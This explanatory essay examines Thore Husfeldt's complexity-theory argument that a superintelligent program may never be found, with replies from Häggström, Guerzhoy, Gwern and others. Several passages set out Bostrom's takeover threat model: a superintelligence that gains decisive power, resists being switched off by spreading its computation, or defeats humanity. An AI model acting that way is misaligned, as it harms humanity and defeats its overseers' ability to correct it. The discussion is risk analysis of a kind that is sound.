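# Thore Husfeldt on superintelligence, computational complexity and AI risk

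## Husfeldt, Bostrom's argument and the basics of complexity theory

Thore Husfeldt is a theoretical computer scientist who studies algorithms at the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU) and at Lund University in Sweden. In 2015 he reviewed *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines much smarter than people could be humanity's last invention and could destroy humanity. Husfeldt accepted that such a program could exist and could be dangerous, but he denied that anyone has good reason to expect to find it. He based this on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size.

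Husfeldt took a PhD at Aarhus University and joined ITU as an associate professor in 2008. He became a professor at Lund in 2012 and at ITU on 1 October 2019, according to ITU's *IT-Universitetet udnævner tre nye professorer i datalogi* (2019). He also chairs the steering committee of ICALP, Europe's main conference in theoretical computer science, as ITU reported in March 2026. He cares about whether people can understand the algorithms that affect them. In a November 2019 profile by ITU, he gave the age of majority as an example. The law counts the days since a person's birth and checks whether they add up to 18 years. A rule that also weighed maturity and intelligence might be more accurate, but Husfeldt thinks a democracy should not want one, because citizens must be able to ask for an explanation of every law that affects them.

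His statements on superintelligence are few:

- April 2015: "The Monster in the Library of Turing", the English version of the review, on Husfeldt's blog.
- April 2015: comments, mostly about brain simulation, under Olle Häggström's *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015), a reply by a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg who takes Bostrom's worry seriously.
- 2015: the Swedish version of the review, Husfeldt's *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* (2015), in the philosophy journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, no. 4, pp. 44–53.
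- 8 May 2017: a recorded conversation, Cast IT's *Olle Häggström* (2017), on the podcast that Husfeldt hosted at ITU.
- 25 April 2019: a university interview, Vibeke Arildsen's *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* (2019) ("Should we fear artificial intelligence?").

The podcast's published description covers the topics of the conversation but attributes no opinion to Husfeldt, so it isn't evidence of his views. The complexity argument is entirely from 2015, when IBM's quiz-winning Watson and Apple's Siri were recent examples of advanced AI.

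### Bostrom's chain of argument

By superintelligence Bostrom and Husfeldt mean a hypothetical agent much smarter than the best human minds in every cognitive activity, including scientific creativity, ordinary good sense and social skill. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, describe the claim that such machines pose a major existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, as the basis of AI risk as a field of study. Bostrom's case for it needs several things to be true together:

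1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Some line of research leads people to it.
3. A superintelligence would gain decisive power over humanity's future.
4. Its goals may not be ours.
5. The outcome may therefore be a catastrophe, up to human extinction.

Husfeldt grants that superintelligence is possible. He reasons that if no program could far surpass human brains, then Einstein's brain would be close to the smartest problem-solver that the laws of logic allow. He finds it unlikely that evolution on one planet reached that limit in a few million generations, and rather smug to suppose that it did.

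Husfeldt also raises no objection to the claims about power and goals. In his own voice, he writes that our future would depend on a superintelligence's decisions much as the gorillas' future depends on ours. He adds that we may be unable to switch it off, since it could spread its computation over many places. He thinks that even an obedient machine could do terrible harm by following a badly worded order literally. Much of the essay summarizes the book, so it would be too strong to say he endorses everything in it. In Häggström's reading, Husfeldt agrees with much of the book but parts ways with Bostrom on a central point.

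That point is whether research will lead to superintelligence. Bostrom surveys several routes, including simulating a whole brain neuron by neuron, enhancing human brains with genetics or implants, networks that become intelligent as a whole, and AI programs based on machine learning or symbolic reasoning. In 2015 Husfeldt judged that none of these had come near the intelligence of even a dimwit, though he noted that all of them were very young. He accepts that a path exists, since evolution followed one to the human brain, but he claims that nobody knows how to recognise it or follow it efficiently, so a superintelligent program could exist forever without anyone finding it.

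This disagreement matters because Bostrom's conclusion needs every step, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Husfeldt offers no probability of his own, but someone who gave the discovery of superintelligence a 1% chance this century could accept all the other steps and still put the chance of this particular catastrophe this century at 1% or less. Anyone who came to think the discovery likely would find few other objections to Bostrom's conclusion in the review.

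### Functionalism

Husfeldt thinks the book rests on an unstated assumption, functionalism, which is the view that a mind is defined by what it computes, whatever material does the computing. A sum is the same on an abacus and on a silicon chip, and a functionalist thinks the same is true of a mind. On this view, if a computer reproduced a brain's neurochemical processes closely enough, the simulation would be a mind, with experiences, a will and the ability to act.

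Husfeldt grants Bostrom's functionalism, which a critic who thinks that only living tissue can be intelligent would attack, and his argument depends on it. In the abstract printed in BARC's *Inaugural Lecture by Professor Thore Husfeldt* (2019), he defines algorithms as "universal descriptions of how to do things". If intelligence is a matter of computation, then a superintelligence also has such a description, a program that someone could in principle write down. Husfeldt pictures a library of every possible program, including this one. Building a superintelligence then becomes a search problem, which complexity theorists have studied for decades. He says he can accept functionalism and still be indifferent to the prospects for AI.

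Bostrom's argument about danger requires only the part of functionalism that says a program could plan and act. The mildest superintelligence in Husfeldt's retelling is very good at goal-directed behaviour but has no consciousness or wishes of its own. A reader who doubts that a program could ever feel anything may still accept that such a program is possible.

### Complexity theory

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows as its input grows. Take a row of *n* switches, each either on or off. An algorithm that compares every switch with every other takes about *n*² steps. This is polynomial growth: the exponent stays fixed however large *n* becomes. An algorithm that tries every possible setting of the switches takes 2ⁿ steps. This is exponential growth: each added switch doubles the work. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks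 like this:

| Switches (*n*) | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Better hardware does little to help the exponential algorithm. Because 2²⁰ is about a million, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time, whereas with the *n*² algorithm it could handle a thousand times as many. But polynomial-time algorithms aren't always fast. One that takes *n*¹⁰ steps would need more than 3,000 years for 100 switches.

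Trying every setting is an example of exhaustive search, which means testing every candidate solution in turn. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a boss at Meta who wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A programmer could check every group of 300, but in a network of a billion people the number of such groups has more than 2,000 digits. The programmer could also try merging small groups of friends into larger ones, or another cleverer method, but nobody knows an algorithm that is significantly faster than checking every group.

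Checking an answer to the same problem is easy. Given a list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs. The class NP consists of problems like this, where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The class P consists of the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time from scratch. One example is deciding whether a chain of friends connects two given users. An algorithm can start from one user, mark that user's friends, then mark their friends, and continue until it reaches the other user or has nobody left to mark. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can find the answer quickly doesn't need to be given a proposed solution.

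An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Theorists show that a problem is NP-hard by translating other problems into it. For example, colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match can be translated into a puzzle with switches and rules. Each country gets a red, a green and a blue switch, and at least one of the three must be on. Neighbouring countries can't both have their red switches on, nor both their green ones, nor both their blue ones. Any setting that obeys all the rules gives a valid colouring, so a fast method for solving such puzzles would also colour maps fast. Such a puzzle is an instance of the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Every problem in NP can be translated into SAT, which makes SAT NP-hard. According to Fortnow, on Computational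 Complexity, theorists have found tens of thousands of problems that translate into one another like this, including map colouring and the search for groups of friends, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves any NP-complete problem, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Fortnow points out that if it were false, some algorithm could find a needle in a haystack with almost no structure to guide it, which seems impossible to him. The conjecture is hard to prove because a proof would have to show that every conceivable efficient algorithm fails.

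The P versus NP question dates from 1971 and was still open in early December 2026, despite several AI proofs on related problems. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. Theorists had regarded this algebraic analogue as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result concerns circuits that only add and multiply, and it does not settle P versus NP. Another project put AI agents to work on P versus NP itself, live on a public website. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) saw no sign in the first day's output that an answer was closer. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a human or a machine.

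The other conjecture that matters here, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), has held up less well. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarizes it as the claim that the worst-case time required to solve SAT is exponential. More exactly, for puzzles whose rules mention three switches each, there is some constant *c* greater than 1 such that every algorithm needs at least *c*ⁿ steps on some puzzles with *n* switches. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP because it also rules out an algorithm that takes about 2 to the power √*n* steps. Such an algorithm would be slower than any polynomial once *n* was large enough, so P ≠ NP allows it, but for 100 switches it would take about a thousand steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every setting.

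Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted it, with a result checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report for *China Science Daily*, 许 (2026) writes that Impagliazzo and Paturi joined the team that made the proof presentable, and that Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. In *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, Самойлова (2026) reported for a Russian science magazine that a model from Anthropic had independently refuted the hypothesis.

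The refutation has almost no practical effect. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules, in the terms used above). No computer could store an input that large. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, noted that the refutation also does not show that P equals NP.

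This bears on Husfeldt because he wrote in a 2015 footnote that many innocent-looking problems are computationally hard, and named P ≠ NP and the ETH as formal versions of that claim. One of the two has since been refuted, and the other remains unproved. His more practical observation, that nobody knows a better method than exhaustive search for many of these problems, still holds for every input size a computer can handle.

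Both conjectures concern worst-case hardness, the difficulty of the hardest inputs. Typical inputs can be far easier. Map colouring is NP-hard, but if a map of a thousand countries contains four that all border one another, three colours are not enough. A computer can find those four quickly and answer "no" without trying any colourings. Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT-solving programs and neural networks work perfectly well on the problems people care about. It is also possible that P equals NP but the algorithm is too slow ever to use.

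Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish what Husfeldt needs. NP-hardness is a property of whole families of problems whose inputs grow without limit. The search for a superintelligent program is a single task, and nobody has shown that it resembles the hard members of any such family. Husfeldt acknowledged this, writing that he was staking the future of human civilisation on an assumption about the difficulty of a problem he could not even define.

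## Why a superintelligent program might never be found

### The library of Turing

Husfeldt took his library from Jorge Luis Borges, whose 1941 story *The Library of Babel* describes a collection of all possible books in one format. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines with 80 characters each, or 1,312,000 characters from an alphabet of 25. Häggström calculates from this that the library holds 25¹³¹²⁰⁰⁰ books, a number with about 1.8 million digits. One of them is *Hamlet*, and a million others are *Hamlet* with one misprint. Nearly all the rest are gibberish, and the librarians despair of finding anything.

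The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the idea to biology in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). His Library of Mendel holds every DNA sequence up to, say, ten billion letters long. Dennett calls the sequences that would produce a viable organism "Vast but Vanishing". They far outnumber the particles in the observable universe, but they make up such a small share of the library that a random pick would practically never hit one.

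In Husfeldt's version, each volume contains program code in Lisp, an early programming language for AI, and each room has a computer to run it on. Most volumes do nothing useful, and many crash the machine. Near the entrance, a visitor finds a program that prints "Hello, world!" next to a volume with the meaningless phrase "Etaoin shrdlu". A librarian points out the code of Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated conversation by rearranging the user's sentences.

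Every algorithm is somewhere in this library. For a functionalist, this means that some volume describes Einstein's brain. That program would respond as Einstein would have to "What is 5 + 5?", "Do you like Brahms?" or "Prove the Riemann hypothesis!" Husfeldt and Bostrom agree that other volumes describe something far smarter, the monster of the essay's title.

### Counting the candidates

Husfeldt calls it a fallacy to think that, if the volume exists, a computer could find it just by running every program on the shelves for long enough, whether that means years or geological ages. He shows why with one of the simplest programs in the library.

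The text `(print "Hello, world!")` has 23 symbols. With an alphabet of 128 symbols, there are about 3 × 10⁴⁸ texts of that length (128²³). A computer that had examined a billion texts a second since the Big Bang, 14 billion years ago, would have examined about 4 × 10²⁶, enough to cover every text of 12 symbols (2 × 10²⁵) but not every text of 13 (2.5 × 10²⁷). A million such computers would have covered every text of 15 symbols. If we extend Husfeldt's calculation to one computer for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, they would have covered every text of 50 symbols.

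The arithmetic applies only to a search that uses no information from its failed attempts. A beginner can type the "Hello, world!" program in under a minute without such a search. To use an example that is not Husfeldt's, suppose the computer could check each symbol separately, as if opening a badly made combination lock that clicks at every correct digit. It would need at most 128 tries for each of the 23 positions, or 2,944 in total, which would take about three microseconds. The library is just as large, but the computer can now use each correct symbol to narrow the search.

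Real programming lies between these extremes. A Lisp program with one missing bracket usually won't run at all, so a nearly correct program can be as useless as a completely wrong one. But a programmer whose code passes six out of ten tests has some idea what to change. Whether people can find a superintelligent program depends on how much of this feedback they get during the search, not on the size of the library.

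### The path that evolution took

Husfeldt acknowledges that exhaustive search isn't the only option, since evolution produced the human brain without it. Mutation and selection took hundreds of millions of years, in environments that favoured cognition, and followed a path of small, successive improvements. He calls this path a gradient, and doubts that people can recognise and follow it.

In a footnote, Husfeldt considers repeating the process by letting programs compete in a simulated world where intelligence is an advantage. He points out that the engineers would then have to simulate whole environments with all the brains in them, when simulating one brain was already the problem.

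Husfeldt's pessimism about finding another path rests partly on the history of AI. Researchers in the 1960s may have believed that symbolic reasoning had put them on the right track, but the field has since abandoned it for statistical methods such as machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples. He called this "an unlikely pathway" because such methods do not aim to build models of cognition.

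He also relies on his own field's failure, over more than a generation, to beat exhaustive search on many problems that look easy. He writes that people have seen more of the library than their grandparents did, but that it's a mistake to conclude they will soon have mapped all of it. One of Häggström's readers made the inductive argument explicit, saying that when nobody can see how to find something without a nearly exhaustive search, the problem usually turns out to be NP-hard or worse.

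### Häggström's objection

Häggström accepts the arithmetic and thinks P ≠ NP is most likely true, but he objects that the library has structure. If neighbouring programs were unrelated, no method could beat blind search and Husfeldt would be right, but then people could not write useful programs either. Häggström draws a comparison with William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, whose book *No Free Lunch* tried to prove Darwinian evolution impossible. Häggström thinks the proof worked only because Dembski had assumed, without saying so, that the space of DNA sequences has no structure. He does not accuse Husfeldt of doing the same. Husfeldt admits that better methods may exist, and the two have different intuitions about whether those methods will be good enough.

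Häggström's own intuition rests on evolution having succeeded without foresight. Human designers can imitate evolution and also make what he calls "clever macro-moves". A programmer can swap one algorithm for another or join two programs together, whereas mutation makes small changes to a genome. None of this requires solving an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. In 2015 he saw a good chance of superintelligence before 2100, "perhaps a lot sooner".

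Another of his readers, writing as a mathematician, suggested that a rather short program might supply a general core of reasoning, on which designers could build the rest. The reader argued that everybody could in principle understand every mathematical result people have established. But blind search fails at 50 symbols, so it still wouldn't find a short core. The suggestion helps only if designers can tell when they are getting closer to the core, so it depends on structure too.

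Häggström is clearly right that the library has structure, but how far that structure extends is less clear. People can find their way among programs of the kind they already write, which doesn't guarantee that they can find programs smarter than any person. Evolution's success in producing intelligence is also hard to interpret as evidence, because only intelligent creatures can consider it. Even if intelligence arose by a rare accident, everyone who wondered about it would live on a planet where it had happened.

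Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist in Toronto, has turned the evolution argument into a dilemma. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) considers someone who thinks that no physical process can tractably produce creatures with human-level language. Since the Earth did produce them, that person must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event took place here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. A third possibility, which suits Häggström better, is that the general problem is hard but nature faced an easy case. Husfeldt avoids the dilemma because he grants that nature had a path. He doubts only that people can follow it with the resources they have, since nature used enormous resources.

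### Is learning too hard?

Neural networks are a good test of how much worst-case hardness matters. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights gives a different program, so training a network means searching part of the library of Turing. One of Häggström's readers said in 2015 that choosing sensible weights is "an NP problem". More exactly, finding the weights that best fit a given set of examples is NP-hard in the worst case.

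Someone who reasoned from worst-case hardness alone would expect training to fail, yet it works. Engineers use a method called gradient descent:

1. Run the network on some examples and measure its error.
2. Calculate, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error.
3. Move all the weights a little in the better direction, and start again.

Each round provides a billion hints for a network with a billion weights, so this loosely resembles the lock that clicks. The method rarely finds the best possible weights, but good weights are enough.

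In *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow describes another way in which learning avoids hard problems. He argues that trained models treat whatever they can't compute as random, much as people treat a coin toss as random because the physics is too complicated to work out. His main theorem concerns cryptographic pseudorandom generators, which are programs whose output no efficient method can distinguish from chance. If a model of the kind he studies predicts that output at least as well as blind guessing does, then the model is essentially the same as blind guessing. This limit on learning would apply to a superintelligence, but it also applies to people, who get by without being able to break ciphers in their heads.

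Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist in Nijmegen, and five co-authors tried to prove something much stronger in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim a formal proof that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. If the proof held, it would supply what Husfeldt lacked in 2015, a precise problem and a reason to think it hard.

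They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples of situations paired with the ways people behave in them. Dr. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a fitting behaviour at least slightly more often than chance. In Husfeldt's terms, this is a search through the shorter volumes of the library. The proof starts from another problem, which theorists already consider intractable. That problem is to decide, from examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, whether some short, efficient program predicts every answer or all short programs do hardly better than a coin toss. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would also solve this problem, since one could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beats chance. They conclude that no such method exists.

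Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument by van Rooij and colleagues. Their informal discussion takes its examples from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a fast program can imitate, including a cryptographic scrambler. They proved that no method can learn everything, which theorists have known since the 1980s, but they did not prove that human behaviour is unlearnable.

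To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to recognise those pictures is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Real data is highly structured. Human chess moves obey the rules, for example, and natural images have regular patterns. A learning method whose built-in assumptions suit that structure can succeed where blind search would fail. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one SAT puzzle hard because SAT in general is NP-complete, and Husfeldt's argument has the same gap.

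Guerzhoy doesn't claim the opposite, that human behaviour is learnable. The reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original. In a later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim more strongly: "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for human-level AI.) They call existing systems decoys but allow that these may match people on well-defined tasks, so a list of successes would not refute their claim. But their confidence rests on the 2024 theorem, which does not cover human behaviour in particular.

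A result about typical cases would help Husfeldt more than one about the worst case. Theorists study typical cases too, and *Computational complexity of deep learning* (Barak, Carrell and Favero, 2024) surveys ways of estimating how hard it is to find a solution planted in random data. But nobody has shown that the search for a superintelligent program resembles such a problem either.

### The forecast about machine learning

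Husfeldt's remark about machine learning is the easiest part of the essay to check against later events, and it has held up badly. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are trained neural networks. They hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, while none of the other routes that Bostrom surveyed has produced anything comparable. Few experts expected this, though. Aaronson recalls in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* that even in 2019 very few people, himself included, expected systems like ChatGPT within a few years.

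Husfeldt's essay uses the Riemann hypothesis as a question for a simulated Einstein, who would presumably have failed to answer it, as the real one would have. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a simple estimate. The example became a test case on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. By the next day, volunteers had compiled the code dozens of times and run it through several independent checkers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct.

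Alpöge and Claude could not have found this proof by blind search. A million computers running since the Big Bang could not have searched through all texts of 16 symbols, and the proof has 17 million lines. Lean can check each intermediate result separately, so a failed attempt does not invalidate the parts that were right. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years before this, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. A generation of failure on some other problem is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in 2015 that the problem will stay unsolved, at least where nobody has proved it hard.

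Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work on the proof over months, and doubts that current AI could have managed without him. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he moved the search out of a simpler setting and into another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He adds that Claude supplied an important idea for a late stage of the proof. Less famous results need much less human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

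Husfeldt doubts machine learning because it doesn't aim to build cognitive models, but this reason looks weak too. Researchers still disagree about whether trained networks resemble minds. *The New Associationism* (2026) explores what the networks would teach us about human learning if they proved to be useful models of it, while granting that they differ profoundly from human minds. van Rooij and Guest regard any comparison between the two as a category error. But if they are right, the networks of 2026 acquired their abilities without being models of cognition, and Husfeldt's reason for doubt was not a good one. A search can also succeed without people understanding what it finds. Landymore (2026) writes in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version of the proof would fill some 60,000 pages, and that mathematicians are still struggling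 to make sense of it.

None of this amounts to superintelligence, which would have to surpass the best people at everything. Marcus argues that not even AGI has arrived, because Alpöge had to guide the work. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky is more worried about where the methods lead. He expects them to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".

That condition leaves some room for Husfeldt's doubt. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but nobody has a comparable test for political judgement or a thirty-year plan. A model can learn from examples what people would do in such cases, but to get much better than people, it would need some way to tell a better answer from the best human one. It is still plausible that nobody can recognise the path to abilities like these, though this is no longer plausible for mathematics. How reassuring this is depends on whether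 AI research itself can be tested. Yudkowsky thinks it can. If he is right, a system that was strong only where tests exist could still help people search for the other abilities.

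## Brain simulation and the speed of capability gains

Husfeldt's search argument is weaker against brain simulation, because engineers could copy the program from a working brain instead of having to find it. Bostrom discusses emulating the brain of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, and writes that once people can emulate small pieces of brain tissue automatically, "the problem reduces to one of scaling". Husfeldt replied, "Well, to me, scaling is the problem." In the Swedish version, he calls scaling the whole problem. He later admitted that he had cherry-picked the passage as the most blatant sign that Bostrom cared little about scaling.

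### The cost of running a brain

This exchange took place in April 2015, in Häggström's reply to the review and the comments under it. Because Husfeldt's remark comes in a passage about exponential growth, Häggström took it to suggest that the computing resources needed to emulate a brain grow exponentially with its size. He saw no reason for that and expected them to grow linearly, or as a low power of the size at worst. One reader thought the exponential growth might arise earlier, in working out how the parts of a brain connect. Häggström answered that this looked more like copying, which takes twice as long for an original twice the size.

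Husfeldt then explained that he had never claimed that brain simulation takes exponential time, nor that it is feasible. His point was that even quadratic growth, where doubling the size quadruples the work, can put a problem out of reach. For example, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 285 million times as many as the worm's. Engineers who can simulate the worm's brain would need 28 doublings of computing power to simulate a human one if the work grows linearly, and 56 if it grows quadratically. At one doubling every two years, that would take 56 years in the linear case and 112 in the quadratic case.

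Husfeldt also estimated how many computers a brain simulation would need. He assumed 10⁹ neurons, the low end of his range, and one operation for every pair of neurons, so simulating one step of the whole brain would take 10¹⁸ operations. If each computer performs 10⁹ operations a second, simulating one step a second would take a billion computers. Husfeldt guessed that a brain might run at 100 steps a second, which would take 100 billion computers.

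A reader objected that each neuron has only about 1,000 connections, so it needs about 1,000 operations per step. Another comment estimated that the human brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. On these figures, a step takes 10¹⁴ operations, and ten million machines could run 100 steps a second.

| Neurons | Connections per neuron | Operations per step | Machines for 100 steps a second |
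|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | all other neurons | 10¹⁸ | 100 billion |
| 10¹¹ | all other neurons | 10²² | 1,000 trillion |
| 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 10 million |

For a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, the assumption about connections alone changes the answer by a factor of 100 million. Husfeldt conceded that he had no reason to assume quadratic time and had only wanted to show that a problem can be infeasible without being NP-hard. He also wrote that nobody knew how to describe what a neuron does, let alone in one operation per step. If each connection needs a thousand operations, the number of machines rises from ten million to ten billion. He wrote that his charitable assumptions probably invalidated the entire calculation. His simulated Einstein might do nothing intelligent.

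Brain simulation looks more feasible on current hardware than it did in 2015. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, as many as a million of Husfeldt's machines. Ten such chips could do the arithmetic for 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Memory is a tighter limit. Storing one byte per connection would take 100 terabytes, and reading all of it 100 times a second would take about 3,000 chips. Large AI data centres have far more. Husfeldt's 100 billion machines are equivalent to 100,000 chips, and companies have already installed that many on single sites. Only simulating 10¹¹ neurons with quadratic growth, which would take a billion chips, still looks out of reach.

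All this assumes that someone has a simulated brain to load. Neuroscientists have had a map of the worm's 302 neurons since the mid-1980s, yet about 30 years later Husfeldt said that nobody yet knew how to describe a neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo that draws on the *State of Brain Emulation 2025* report, lists scanning as a requirement along with "functionalization", which means turning a wiring diagram into a model that behaves like the brain.

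Scanning is expensive too. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust for mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. People would then have to check the automated tracing of the neurons, which would cost another $7–21 billion. The project could take 17 years. If the costs grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would cost $250–370 billion to image and $9–26 trillion to check.

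Häggström's linear growth is compatible with Husfeldt's complaint, because scaling can be the problem even without an explosion if the cost per neuron is high enough. But most of this cost is for human checking, and software that traced neurons reliably would remove most of that work. This cost is therefore a poor reason to think that brain emulation will stay out of reach.

### Ten Einsteins or one fast one

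Husfeldt asked how much faster a working simulation of Einstein's brain would have to run to come close to a superintelligence. He also asked whether one Einstein at ten times the speed would be better than ten Einsteins ("Say, Princeton's faculty in the 1940s"). Both options need ten times the computing power. He remarked that people already have a pleasant way of producing new brains, but he didn't answer the question.

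How ten Einsteins compare with one Einstein running ten times faster depends on how much of the work can be divided. Suppose a project would take one Einstein ten years, and one of those years consists of steps that must be done in order. The fast Einstein finishes in one year. Ten Einsteins need one year for the sequential steps and 0.9 years for the rest, or 1.9 years in total. But ten different people may have ideas that one person would never have, though ten copies of the same brain would lose some of that advantage. Extra speed also doesn't help when the work has to wait for outside events, such as the solar eclipse of 1919, which provided an early test of Einstein's theory of gravity.

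Ten times is a modest figure by the standards of 2026. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), the mathematician David Harvey writes that he spent two weeks of very hard work on an AI-written paper in his own specialty and understood a small fraction of it. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 seemed to him to read and understand the whole paper in a few minutes, judging by its correct answers to fiddly technical questions. Harvey also thinks that AI now solves hard mathematical problems far better than any human. Husfeldt's comparison leaves out the possibility that a machine might have better thoughts as well as more of them.

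### Would self-improvement slow down?

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people who study AI risk disagree about how fast it would be. A fast takeoff would leave little time to correct mistakes. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that an AI system able to do AI research could design a better system, which could then design an even better one.

Husfeldt has no worked-out position on brain simulation or the speed of capability gains. His essay mentions self-improvement only where he summarises Bostrom. He writes that speculation about finding the "monster" (a superintelligence) must rest on computational thinking, in which the growth rate of computing resources is a core question. He doesn't conclude that takeoff will be slow, though one could infer this because each gain in intelligence may need much more computing than the last.

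Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, thinks that making a mind twice as intelligent probably takes more than twice the effort. Suppose the effort grows with the square of the intelligence, and a mind at level 1 can build one at level 2. If a mind's capacity for research is proportional to its level, and every generation has the same time and computing power, then a mind at level *I* can build one at level 2√*I*. The levels run 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, and never pass 4. Gwern Branwen quotes Naam at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and tries to refute him.

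Gwern mainly objects to the model's assumption that computing power is fixed. If each generation instead gets twice as much computing power as the one before, the levels keep doubling. The speed of takeoff in the model therefore depends on how quickly an AI system could obtain more computing power, which is close to what Husfeldt called a core question. Gwern adds that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to go on forever to matter, since one that stopped at four times the human level would still leave people far behind.

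Naam's broader case also depends on the assumption that small gains in problem-solving have small consequences. Gwern reconstructs this argument but rejects nearly every step of it. In the reconstruction, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, earns only slightly more from them, and never turns this into a large advantage.

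Hard problems often have easy cases or good approximate answers. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but programs have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. They have also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Constant factors, which complexity theorists ignore, also matter. Better code and specialised chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster without changing how its running time grows with the size of the input.

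Small advantages can also decide a contest. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak chess rating of 2882 with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo about 94% of the points in a single game. If that is also its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches, even though neither player can search the whole tree of possible moves. Gwern quotes Aaronson making the same point about robots trying to defeat humanity. They would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not a way to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Once a capable program exists, its owner can also copy it onto every available computer.

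These are good replies to Naam, but only some of them apply to the argument of Husfeldt, whom Gwern does not mention. Gwern asks what an AI could do once it existed, while Husfeldt doubts that anyone will find one. The point about easy cases applies to both, but the point about beating rivals doesn't help anyone who is still looking for the program.

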